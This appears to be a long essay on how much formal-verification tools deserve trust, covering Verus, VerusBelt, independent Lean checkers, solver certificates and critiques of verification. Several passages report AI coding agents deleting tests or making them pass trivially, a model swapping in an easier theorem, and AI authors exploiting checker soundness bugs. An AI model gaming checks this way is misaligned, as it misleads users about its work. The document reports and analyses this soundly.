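A Verus proof depends on the correctness of several tools as well as the specification. Z3 checks only formulas, so the code that translates Rust into formulas has to be right. If that code left out the formula stating that lo + hi does not overflow, Z3 could correctly prove the remaining formulas and Verus would accept the faulty midpoint function. Z3 has to be right too, and so does Singular, an algebra program that Verus can use for equations about remainders. Verus also relies on the Rust compiler,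 including the borrow checker, whose results it does not recheck.

Programmers can add assumptions of their own. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the ways to do so, which include:

- `assume` makes Verus accept a statement without proof. After `assume(false)`, everything that follows in that part of the program verifies.
- `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its body. On a proof function, this creates an axiom.
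- `assume_specification` attaches an unproved specification to a function from elsewhere, such as a library.
- `external` makes Verus ignore a piece of code.

If the programmer put `external_body` on the faulty midpoint function, Verus would accept it and let every caller assume that the result is between lo and hi. The official Verus guide warns in *Calling unverified code from verified code* that wrong specifications of this kind can subvert Verus's guarantees. Yet almost every real program needs some unchecked specifications because it calls unverified code. Temporary assumptions are also useful while writing a proof, and Gordon and Weinhold used them to find out which fact was missing. A reviewer can search the source for markers such as `external_body`, but still has to judge whether each assumption is true.

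Verus comes with many assumptions. Its library supplies unproved specifications for standard Rust types such as `Vec`, a growable list, and `HashMap`, a lookup table. The developers try to limit what they assume. For example, a programmer can define equality for a new type in any way, so Verus relies on a type's equality behaving properly only if someone has proved or explicitly assumed that it does.

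The standard library that Rust programs rely on has about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 that are safe to call but use unsafe code internally, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* by Cook, Delmas and colleagues. Developers reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the library over three years. Amazon and the Rust Foundation are running a public campaign to verify it. Four tools are in regular use, and four more, including Verus, are under review.

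The bootloader's proof is short, but it depends on other code that must be trusted. The finished source has 2,074 lines. It relies on Rust's core library (59,857 lines), Verus's library (19,598) and the hardware platform's base library (8,931), as well as 53 lines of assembly code. Gordon and Weinhold use only a small part of the three libraries, so these line counts overstate how much code they trust.

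More importantly, their specification leaves the predicate for "this address has been cleared" undefined. Verus can derive that an address has been cleared only from the assumed specifications of library functions and the assembly code. It therefore proved that the cleared ranges together cover all the memory they should, provided that the trusted code meets its specifications. This is useful because it is easy to leave a gap between two ranges by mistake, but it is weaker than a proof that the secrets are gone. Gordon and Weinhold also assume that no other copies of the secrets exist.

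### VerusBelt

Verus's permissions and other special types are a possible source of unsoundness. One such type, a container, lets threads share a ghost object. A thread opens the container, briefly owns the object and puts it back. If a thread could open the same container twice at once, it would own two copies of a permission that is supposed to be unique, and could use them to prove a contradiction. To prevent this, Verus tracks which containers are open, but this is one of many rules that interact with one another and with Rust's. In 2024, Hance's *Verifying Rust code with ghost state and invariants* still described a proof that these rules are sound as ongoing work.

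VerusBelt is that proof, for a large subset of Verus. It gives each type a precise meaning, which includes the memory that a value's owner controls. A `Box`, Rust's ordinary owning pointer, is an address together with control of the memory there. A program can split a `Box` into a `PPtr`, which is only the address, and a `PointsTo`, which is only the control, and can put them back together if the addresses match. Using a `PPtr` with its matching `PointsTo` is therefore as safe as using a `Box`.

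VerusBelt's main theorem is about undefined behaviour, meaning errors such as using freed memory, after which Rust guarantees nothing. Suppose a function takes no arguments and requires nothing of its caller. If it follows VerusBelt's typing rules and every precondition inside it holds, running it causes no undefined behaviour. The theorem covers multithreaded programs. Hance and colleagues checked the whole proof in Rocq, so part of the case for trusting Verus, which has no small kernel of its own, now rests on Rocq's.

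VerusBelt also describes how Verus could support mutable references more fully. An existing method represents such a reference by its current value and a prediction of its value when the borrow ends. Combining this method carelessly with ghost code leads to a paradox, because a program could read the prediction, add one and store the result as the final value, making a number equal to itself plus one. VerusBelt avoids this by keeping predictions out of ghost variables.

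VerusBelt does not verify the Verus software. It leaves out the translation from Rust to formulas, as well as Z3 and the other solvers, so users still have to trust that these are free of bugs. It also does not cover the assumed specifications for `Vec` and `HashMap`, and its model of Rust is simpler than the real language.

The proof also treats ghost code as if the compiler kept it, so it cannot rule out mistakes in erasing it. If a faulty version of Verus accepted ghost code with an infinite loop, any claim placed after the loop would count as true because the program would never reach it. Once Verus erased the loop, the program would reach that point, and the claim could be false. The first Verus paper proves that erasure is valid, but only for a small model language that lacks threads and most of the features VerusBelt covers.

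## The case for using more than one checker

Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean's kernel accepted it, or a program because Z3 returned `unsat`, relies on a single implementation. Supporters of a third view think no implementation, however small, deserves that much trust. They want separately written programs to recheck each proof, developers to prove their checkers correct, and solvers to supply evidence that another program can check.

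Carneiro bases the case for more than one checker on the soundness bugs that appeared after Lean 4 added features to the kernel. Ordinary testing is a weak defence against such bugs, because they are rare and usually involve a case the developer never thought of.

### Rechecking an exported proof

An independent checker is a second implementation of a kernel, written separately so that it is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes. For Lean, the process has three steps:

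1. A tool called lean4export writes the theorem, its proof term and everything they depend on to a text file. Each piece of a term gets a numbered entry, and later entries refer to earlier ones by number.
2. The checker reads the file and rebuilds the terms. It never runs the author's Lean code.
3. It checks every definition and theorem with its own code for working out types and comparing terms.

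The format is verbose. In the forum discussion *Lean Kernel Arena*, started by Breitner (2026), one user counted 572 lines for the theorem that n + succ m = succ (n + m), which has a one-word proof. But it doesn't depend on any of Lean's own code, so programmers can write a checker in any language, and have done so in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and even the typesetting language TeX.

The best-known independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, users can choose which axioms it allows. It also rechecks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes. Bailey says this is because nanoda has only one job, so it can use simpler data structures.

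Native evaluation limits what an independent checker can confirm. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), an algebra paper, comes with a Lean proof that runs 25 large calculations as compiled code outside the kernel. An independent checker could recheck the rest of the proof only if the proof recorded those 25 results as axioms, and readers would still have to trust Lean's compiler for those results.

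All the checkers also read the same file. If the theorem in that file isn't the one the user intended, every checker can correctly accept its proof, so running more of them doesn't reveal the mistake.

Rechecking is still mostly for experts. Lean FRO plans to make it routine, according to its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027. A new command, `lake check`, will export a project and recheck it with the official kernel. Users will be able to name another checker, such as nanoda, or add `--paranoid` to run every kernel that ships with Lean. They will also be able to skip the kernel during ordinary builds and leave all the checking to `lake check`. Lean will also include Comparator, a tool that compares a proved theorem with a trusted statement.

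### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that tests Lean checkers against one another. Its downloadable tests include 140 valid proofs, which a checker should accept, and 97 invalid ones, which it should reject. Ten more valid proofs are too large for the download. Another 30 tests are corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and finally by how long they take to check Mathlib. Checkers may decline tests that use features they don't support, and the Arena counts a crash or a timeout as declining. It calculates times from the number of instructions a checker executes, so the computer's speed doesn't affect the ranking.

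In February 2026 the Arena had five checkers, and by late November it had 36 entries. Here are some of them:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 16.0 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 s |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 min |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 1 | 8.4 min |
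| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 | Did not finish |

Twenty-seven of the 36 entries accept none of the invalid proofs. However, some of the tests come from bugs that developers have already found and fixed. For instance, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a proof that exploited a collision between two hashes, the short codes a kernel uses to recognise terms it has seen before. A checker that passes all 97 tests may therefore still have other bugs.

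There are also fewer than 36 independent implementations. The official kernel appears in two versions, and several other checkers appear both in their original form and compiled or translated for a different platform. An earlier round included sonanoda, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes as a modified copy of nanoda. Lean4Lean derives directly from the C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

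### When two checkers make the same mistake

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bogus proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same bogus proof only one time in a million. The general formula is:

`P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)`

The benefit of a second checker depends on how often it accepts bogus proofs that the first one missed. Suppose checkers A and B each accept one in 1,000 bogus proofs. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same bogus proof one time in a million. If B instead accepts 10% of the bogus proofs that get past A, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. A third checker with the same weaknesses would barely improve it.

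The Arena's results suggest that checkers' mistakes are far from independent. Nine entries accept at least one invalid proof, and six of those, from four projects, accept the same one, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Counting one entry from each project, nanoclo makes 2 mistakes, vow-lean-kernel 2, lazylean 3 and metalean-fast 5. If these mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 invalid tests, the chance that all four entries would share at least one would be about 1 in 15,000. Some tests are harder than others, which is one reason separate programmers make the same mistakes.

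Another reason is that Lean has no complete specification for checkers to follow. Breitner asked whether the specification was simply the official kernel, "including all possible incompletenesses or other strange corner case behavior". A programmer who copies the official kernel's behaviour may copy a mistake. nanoda once accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. The bug could not be used to prove False, but Bailey added the missing check because the official kernel had it.

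AI makes new checkers much easier to write, but these checkers may add to the problem, because several written by one model could all contain that model's misunderstandings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote all of one such checker, vow-lean-kernel, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*.

Using several checkers gives less protection when someone is looking for bugs on purpose. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's kernel and nanoda have accepted the same bogus proof, and a single proof can also exploit unrelated bugs in the two. An attacker therefore doesn't need a bug that both checkers share. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding a usable bug in each of three checkers, the chance of defeating all three is 0.8%. If an AI system can raise the chance for each checker to 90%, the chance of defeating all three rises to 73%.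 More checkers are a good defence against accidents, but each one also has to be hard to break to stop a capable attacker.

Requiring every checker to agree also has a drawback, because any one of them can block a valid proof. Lean4Lean rejects seven of the Arena's valid tests, including the 1.5 GB `navier-stokes-euler`, which both nanoda and the official kernel accept. Someone then has to find out which checker is wrong. This work is often worthwhile, and Breitner reports that writing tests for the Arena exposed mistakes in both nanoda and Lean4Lean.

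### Proving a checker correct

Agreement between checkers is indirect evidence that they are correct. A developer can also state the rules of the logic formally and prove that the checker follows them. The table compares three projects that do this. Candle, by Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell (2022), is a verified version of HOL Light.

| Project | What its developers have proved | Level of code | What remains |
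|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Lean | The main type-checking functions follow Lean's rules, given a fixed set of earlier definitions | Lean source code | Inductive types, adding definitions, and some properties of the logic |
| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly the well-typed terms in a large part of Rocq's logic | Rocq source code | Termination and the guard condition, which it assumes, and some features of Rocq |
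| Candle | Every theorem the program outputs is valid in higher-order logic | Machine code | The proof assistant used for the proof, the set theory it assumes, and the hardware |

The level of code at which a checker is verified matters because computers run machine code. A proof about Lean4Lean's source code doesn't rule out a mistake in Lean's compiler, so anyone who runs Lean4Lean has to trust the compiler as well. MetaRocq's developers have verified one step of compilation, the removal of types and proofs, but users still depend on other tools to produce a program they can run.

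Candle goes furthest, with a theorem about its machine code. Its developers wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, and combined that proof with one about the kernel. This was possible partly because Candle uses HOL Light's logic, which is much simpler than Lean's or Rocq's. That supports Paulson's argument for keeping features out of the kernel.

MetaRocq cannot yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacks eta-conversion and one of Rocq's ways of reusing a definition at different universe levels. Carneiro worked in the opposite order, first writing a checker that could handle all of Mathlib and then starting to prove it correct. The most important unfinished part of the proof covered adding new definitions, which a kernel must do to be usable. In January 2026, the POPL paper *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* noted that nobody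 had formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound. By November 2026, though, two Lean checkers had proofs of correctness.

Even an unfinished proof can reveal a bug. Lean stores a short summary with each expression so the kernel can quickly tell whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro could not prove that this summary was always right, and found that it was wrong when an internal counter overflowed. Lean then printed an error message but carried on with a summary of 0, which means "no variables".

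Someone could exploit this by starting with a universe variable u and applying max(0, ·) 2²⁴ times, about 16.8 million. The operation never changes its input, so the result still equals u. But the kernel would treat the result as independent of u, and therefore as equal to the same expression built from any other universe v. It would follow that Prop equals Type 0, which makes the logic inconsistent. A tester would be unlikely to try that many nested operations.

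Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the counter overflows. This protects users but leaves a gap in Carneiro's proof. The proof still assumes a property of the summary that is false under the definition visible in Lean, even though no running program can reach a counterexample.

Carneiro made Lean4Lean follow Lean's C++ kernel closely, so a proof about one is also evidence about the other. A checker with a completely different design would be less likely to repeat the C++ kernel's mistakes, but proving it correct would provide much less evidence about the kernel that most people use.

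### What a system cannot prove about itself

Lean's developers might hope to go further and prove in Lean that its logic can never prove False. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if the logic is consistent. The argument applies to any system that can do basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check:

1. Proofs are finite texts, so numbers can encode them. "Lean can prove this statement" is then itself a claim about numbers.
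2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when Lean cannot prove G.
3. If Lean could prove G, it could also check that proof and conclude that G is provable. That contradicts G, so Lean would be inconsistent. A consistent Lean therefore cannot prove G.
4. This reasoning uses only arithmetic, so Lean can carry it out and prove "if Lean is consistent, then G".
5. If Lean could also prove its own consistency, it could combine the two and prove G. By step 3, it would then be inconsistent.

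Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

Gödel's theorem still allows a proof that a checker follows its rules, because that claim can be true whether or not the rules are consistent. Such a proof is useful because programmers make mistakes in code far more often than logicians find contradictions in well-studied logics. The counter overflow, for example, was a mistake in the program, and nothing in Lean's rules permitted it. With a verified checker, a reader can examine a few pages of rules instead of thousands of lines of code.

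Carneiro also cannot prove that his checker, Lean4Lean, always finishes, because Lean's rules allow some computations that never end. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough to check Mathlib. Stopping early is safe because the checker does not accept the proof it was checking.

Proving a Lean checker correct in Lean is somewhat circular, since a bug in Lean's kernel could cause it to accept a faulty proof about the checker. Other checkers can recheck that proof, or developers can write it in a different system. Candle's developers used HOL4, a separate proof assistant.

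A consistent logic can still prove false statements about numbers. For example, if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent, then adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" gives a theory that is also consistent but proves that false statement. So a proof that Lean is consistent if some set theory is consistent doesn't guarantee that Lean's theorems about numbers are true.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who accepts those axioms should therefore accept what Lean proves about such statements, provided the checker is correct. The result covers the twin prime conjecture and the claim that the midpoint formula is correct for all lo and hi, but not statements about all functions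 on the real numbers.

Bresolin and Mamino used Lean to check the proof that Lean can match set theory. The other direction, that set theory can match Lean, suggests a way to translate Lean proofs into Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory. This would require verifying a Lean kernel in Isabelle/ZF, and they are not sure it would be practical. The translation would give Lean's users a check that uses a different logic as well as different code.

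### Certificates from solvers

A second SMT solver can also recheck Z3's answer, but it has to repeat the whole search and may fail to find a proof. A certificate avoids this by recording the steps that matter. Consider the clauses from the earlier example of clause learning:

```
1. not q or s
2. not q or t
3. not s or not t
```

The solver learned the clause "not q" and writes it in a certificate, along with the clause numbers 1, 2 and 3. The checker supposes that q is true. Clause 1 then forces s to be true, clause 2 forces t to be true, and clause 3 fails, so the checker adds "not q" to its list without guessing. It accepts the certificate if the list eventually includes a clause with no letters, which nothing can make true.

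Arithmetic can be just as easy to check. In the midpoint proof, write d for hi − lo, and m for half of d, rounded down. To show that r cannot exceed hi, the solver has to refute these three inequalities together:

```
m > d
d ≥ 2m
d ≥ 0
```

The certificate lists the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives the contradiction 2m + 2d > 2d + 2m. It doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers. For a statement that begins "for every j", the certificate records which values of j the solver used, so the checker doesn't have to search for them with triggers.

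The solver cvc5, developed mainly at Stanford and the University of Iowa, can produce certificates for most of its reasoning. A small standalone program can check them, or a user can bring them into a proof assistant. There are two main ways to do this:

- lean-smt is a Lean tactic that translates a goal into cvc5's language and turns each step of the certificate into part of a Lean proof term. Lean's kernel then checks the term against the original goal, so users don't have to trust cvc5 or the translation.
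- SMTCoq uses a certificate checker that is itself a Rocq program with a proof of correctness. Rocq's kernel runs this program on the certificate. If the result is "true", the correctness theorem gives the user a proof of the original formula.

Rebuilding every step can produce a very large proof term. SMTCoq avoids this because the kernel only runs a program, but its developers must verify the checking code for each new kind of step. lean-smt also needs new code for each kind, though a mistake there produces only a proof that the kernel rejects. Lean's `bv_decide` takes a similar approach to SMTCoq for fixed-width binary numbers, but it runs its verified checker by native evaluation.

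Both tools cover less than the solvers do. SMTCoq mainly handles formulas without quantifiers, which excludes most queries from a program verifier. lean-smt supports quantifiers and linear arithmetic, but it cannot rebuild every step that cvc5 might take, and a single missing step leaves the proof incomplete.

### Certificates for Verus

Verus does not check certificates from Z3 or any other solver. It has an experimental option to use cvc5 instead of Z3, but it accepts cvc5's answer unchecked. Switching solvers is also difficult, because programmers adjust their proofs until they work with Z3, and another solver may choose different values for the quantified variables.

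Sundance is the closest thing to a certificate-producing solver for Verus, but it does not support bit vectors or nonlinear arithmetic. Programs that need either would still need Z3 for those queries, and a few such queries would keep Z3 in the trusted base.

The slowdown is easier to manage than the gaps in coverage. Producing proofs slows Z3's answers to Verus queries but rarely prevents them. A programmer could therefore use Z3 without proof production while editing, then run a slower, proof-producing solver once before each release. Most mistakes would still show up within seconds, and the released version would not depend on the solver's search being correct.

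Certificates would remove Z3 from Verus's trusted base, but not the code that translates Rust into formulas, which VerusBelt doesn't cover either. To complete the chain of proof from Rust code to a small checker, someone would have to verify that translator or make Verus produce evidence that each translation is correct.

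## The case that the main risks lie outside the checker

Even if a small verified checker confirmed every step in that chain, from the Rust source to the final claim, that would show only that a formal statement follows from formal assumptions. A fourth view is that verified programs mostly fail for reasons no checker can detect: the theorem states the wrong requirement or describes the machine wrongly, or the fault is in code that nobody verified. People who hold this view would rather work on those problems than on a second kernel.

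Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on the Python testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes four things in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people want, the specification that describes what a system does, the implementation that does it, and what happens in reality. People care about what happens in reality, and each step on the way there can introduce a mistake. A checker can compare two of the four only if someone has described both formally.

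The midpoint function from the first section has such a gap. Its postcondition is lo ≤ r ≤ hi, and a function that always returns lo satisfies it. Every checker would correctly accept the proof, but a search routine using this function would at best move through the list one entry at a time instead of halving the range.

Unverified code causes other failures. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow found by running a verified compression program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

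### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

The argument is almost as old as program verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work, which exposes most serious mistakes. Mathematicians rarely derive the theorem from axioms. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected proofs about programs to be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so these proofs would never earn the same trust.

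De Millo and colleagues had three further objections. Success with small textbook programs did not show the method would work for large ones. Real programs keep changing, and each change would require a new proof. And a specification for a real program is itself so complicated that it will contain mistakes. They imagined a programmer who submits 20,000 lines to an automatic verifier, then corrects and resubmits them. The answer would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because in their view anything that large and complex has flaws.

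The paper found a receptive audience. Pomerantz (1979), who managed business computing at a services company, wrote to the journal to thank the three for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, criticized the paper in his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later credited it with excellent observations but thought it had framed the debate badly, as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification. He said only the most naive advocates believed in that kind, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

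Machine checking answers the central objection. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, because the checkers have examined every step. The prediction about large programs was also wrong. seL4 and the systems verified with Verus are real software, and in November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Changing a verified program still takes a lot of work, though much less if an AI can repair the proof.

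The objection about specifications still stands. Mathematicians trust Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis because many of them have read and used the definitions behind it, which is the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. The specification for a company's billing software gets much less of this scrutiny, because perhaps only a few people will ever read it.

De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a proof of agreement between a program and its specification is worth little unless the two have independent origins. In practice, programmers adjust each after seeing the other fail, until the two match. The problem is worse when one AI model writes both, because a single misunderstanding can put the same error in both.

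### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more radical objection in *Program verification*. He argued that the term "program verification" confuses algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove facts about it. A running program is a physical process, and logic alone can't guarantee what it will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

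The correct midpoint formula gives 225 for the inputs 200 and 250. If a memory fault flips the highest of the result's eight bits, it becomes 97, the same wrong answer that the faulty formula gives, even though the theorem is still true.

The responses to Fetzer were hostile. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused him of misrepresenting the field, which had never aimed for an absolute guarantee, and criticised the editors for publishing him. McCarthy (1989) replied in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* with a list of questions and answers. The first traces the practice to small programs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved correct in the 1940s.

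In a few lines to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) refuted the claim that nobody can verify a physical program at all. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step of logic. But such a specification doesn't restrict what the program does, so the example is of no use to Fetzer's opponents.

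Ilya Sergey, chief scientist of &Truth, compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge, according to Inc. Russia. Those calculations depend on assumptions about the strength of steel, which engineers test separately, and nobody considers the calculations worthless for that reason.

Machine checking does not answer Fetzer's objection, because the checker also runs on a physical computer. Developers can assume less about the machine by describing it in more detail. DeepMind's proof covers Signal's compiled code, and its 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers must trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Any such description, however detailed, still relies on claims about hardware that only measurement can support.

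### Andronick and Klein on specifications written by AI

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the proof of seL4, now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who let AI automate the specification may get a false sense of security. Since they make their living from verification, they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

A programmer who asks an AI for a specification, a program and a proof, and reads only the checker's verdict, learns only that the AI's program agrees with the AI's description of it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, by Hillel Wayne, describes an AI-written security specification that includes an assertion that a system refuses unsigned data. The assertion only restates the specification's own definition of what the system accepts.

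Supporters of AI-written proofs accept much of this. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and thinks the hard part will then be getting the specification right. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification for Signal. That was sensible for a protocol that protects so many people's messages, but most software projects have no such experts, even if an AI writes their proofs.

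### Wilson on testing and "evil genies"

Will Wilson runs Antithesis, which sells software testing. Its service runs a customer's program in a simulated environment, tries many unusual situations and can replay any failure exactly. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the code. Wilson also notes that a proof does not protect against broken hardware or users' mistakes.

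Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every Raft implementation the company had tested, "despite the investment in formal methods". Raft is a procedure that lets several computers agree on the order of a series of operations, and the bugs broke that guarantee. But "investment in formal methods" could mean many things, and a proof that the procedure is correct doesn't cover a program later written to implement it. The bugs are a good reason not to rely on a verified design alone, but they are much weaker evidence about verified code.

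Large systems can also fail when every part works. In the abstract of a keynote for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan argues that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable. Testing the whole system can reveal such failures even if nobody has specified how the parts should interact.

Wilson's more original argument is that strict checks can lead AI to satisfy the check rather than the user. He made it in *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), an episode of the podcast Signals and Threads. Jane Street, the trading firm that produces the podcast, is both a customer of Antithesis and an investor in it. Wilson recalled older tools that generated programs from specifications, which he called "evil genies" because they produced exactly what the user had asked for and not what the user wanted. Language models do better because they try to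 guess what the user wants, but if a checker keeps rejecting their work, they start looking for anything that will pass. Wilson has seen Claude Code delete tests, or make them pass trivially, when a task was too hard for it. He thinks a more powerful and less forgiving check probably makes this worse, and could also lead an AI to produce badly organised code that is hard to extend.

He was judging from experience and had no measurements. Developers can stop an AI from deleting a specification by keeping it in a file the AI cannot change. It is harder to stop the AI from exploiting an incomplete specification, as with the compressor described earlier, which returned its input unchanged.

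Wilson recommends using many methods, including proof where the problem suits it, because no method finds every bug. For a function whose only input is a 32-bit number, he would simply try all four billion or so values.

### Buterin on proof as one defence among several

Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain on which a bug in a program can let a thief take money that nobody can recover. In *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026), he is enthusiastic about having AI write fast low-level code together with Lean proofs, but he argues that "provably correct" software is not correct in the ordinary sense of doing what its developers intended. He says no proof can compare a program with those intentions because they are too complex to read in full or put into a computer.

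One of his examples, taken from a 2004 critique by Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz, is an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin proposed in 1979. It squares a message and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. Rabin proved that anyone who could recover messages from their encrypted forms could also find the two primes, which people believe to be very hard for large n. Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that the same reasoning gives an attack. With n = 77, it works like this:

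1. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder, 23, to the owner of the key as though it were an encrypted message.
2. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the remainder 23. They are 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. Suppose the owner decrypts the message as 45 and the attacker learns this. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, whose largest common factor with 77 is 7, so the attacker now knows both primes, 7 and 11.

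An answer of 32 works too, while with 10 or 67 the attacker would have to try again with another number. Rabin's theorem was true, and a proof checker would have accepted it, but the theorem didn't cover an attacker who could get messages decrypted.

Buterin's recent examples come from a verified C compiler and from cryptographic code by the company Cryspen. He says that in each case the developers had either verified only part of the code or left an important property out of the specification. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with Cryspen, also reports an error in one of the company's specifications.

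Fetzer's objection is also a practical problem for hardware. An attacker who measures a device's power use over many encryptions may be able to work out the secret key. A proof that the device resists this attack needs a mathematical model of what the attacker can measure. One common model limits how many points in a circuit the attacker can observe, but it misses signals that depend on how a value changes.

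Buterin responds by treating tests, types and proofs as different ways of stating the same intention. His example is a short program for the Fibonacci numbers. The code gives the rule for computing them, the types require every value to be a whole number, and the tests list the first ten values and the one at position 15, which is 610. A mistake in one will often conflict with another. Proof allows many more such comparisons. An AI could write a fast version in assembly language and prove that it always gives the same result as a slow, readable one. Ten friends could each list properties that the program should have. If a property fails, either the program or that property is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

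As with independent checkers, this works only if the statements don't share a mistake. Buterin acknowledges that ten provably equivalent versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could all contain the same fatal flaw, although he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions. He thinks proof is most useful where the goal is much simpler than the code, as in advanced cryptography. He would put the most effort into a small "secure core", such as part of an operating system, and run everything else with as few permissions as possible.

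### The questions that divide the four views

Buterin relies on Lean's kernel, and supporters of small kernels can accept everything he says about intentions. The disagreement is over where the next serious failure is likely to come from, and so where to spend effort. Evidence can help to settle four questions:

1. How often do checkers accept false proofs? If kernels almost never do, a second checker adds little. If solvers do so far more often than kernels, Verus users are taking a larger risk than Lean users.
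2. Do specifications say what people meant? If they are often wrong, Andronick and Klein are right to worry, and better checkers won't help.
3. Does the theorem hold of the program that runs? Bugs in compilers, runtimes and unverified libraries would be a reason to extend proofs down to machine code, or to keep testing verified programs.
4. Can AI supply proofs for real software at scale? The main reason to accept a solver's unchecked answer is that it saves people work. That reason loses much of its force if an AI can write a full proof for a kernel to check.

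The answers to all of these questions also depend on whether the proof's author may exploit the checker. Such an author might look for a soundness bug or take a simpler shortcut. Buterin reports that Leanstral, a small model trained to write Lean, once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. Comparing the proved statement with the original catches this substitution, but it would not reveal that the kernel had accepted an invalid proof of the original statement.

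## How often checkers have accepted false proofs

Rocq, Lean and Z3 have all accepted false claims. By 2024 the Rocq developers had fixed 49 bugs they class as critical. Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs in one month of 2026, and one testing campaign found more than 150 in Z3 in about a year. These figures can't be used to rank the three tools, because people looked for the bugs in different ways and counted different things. Most of the bugs in Rocq and Lean required an input that nobody would write by accident, whereas random testing was enough to find the ones in Z3.

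### Rocq's list of critical bugs

The Rocq developers publish a list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, which came out in 2004. The copy in Debian's *critical-bugs.md* runs to version 8.20, from 2024. It has six bugs that were still open and 49 fixed ones:

| Component | Fixed bugs | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines, which compare terms by calculating | 19 | Multiplication gave wrong answers on 32-bit computers |
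| Universes | 7 | The kernel lost track of a required relation between two levels |
| Typing rules, including the guard checker | 6 | The guard checker miscounted the position of a variable |
| Library axioms and definitions | 6 | An axiom contradicted one of the kernel's own rules |
| Modules | 5 | A built-in operation could stand in for anything an interface required |
| Built-in access to the fields of a record | 3 | The guard checker ignored some arguments |
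| Other | 3 | The separate checker trusted damaged files |

*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020), which presents part of MetaRocq, reports an average of one critical bug a year. The full list of 49 averages about two and a half a year. It includes bugs in libraries as well as in the kernel, and new Rocq features have also introduced bugs. At least eleven of the 49 concern built-in numbers and arrays, which Rocq provides to speed up calculations. The ability to compute has been the largest source of bugs in Rocq, though it is also the best argument for a large kernel.

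Rocq comes with a second program, coqchk, that rechecks compiled files. It leaves out the kernel's two fastest ways of calculating, and the list marks 16 of the 19 conversion bugs as not affecting it. Of the 49 bugs across all components, 23 did not affect coqchk. For many of the others, the developers either don't know whether coqchk was affected or found that it had the same bug.

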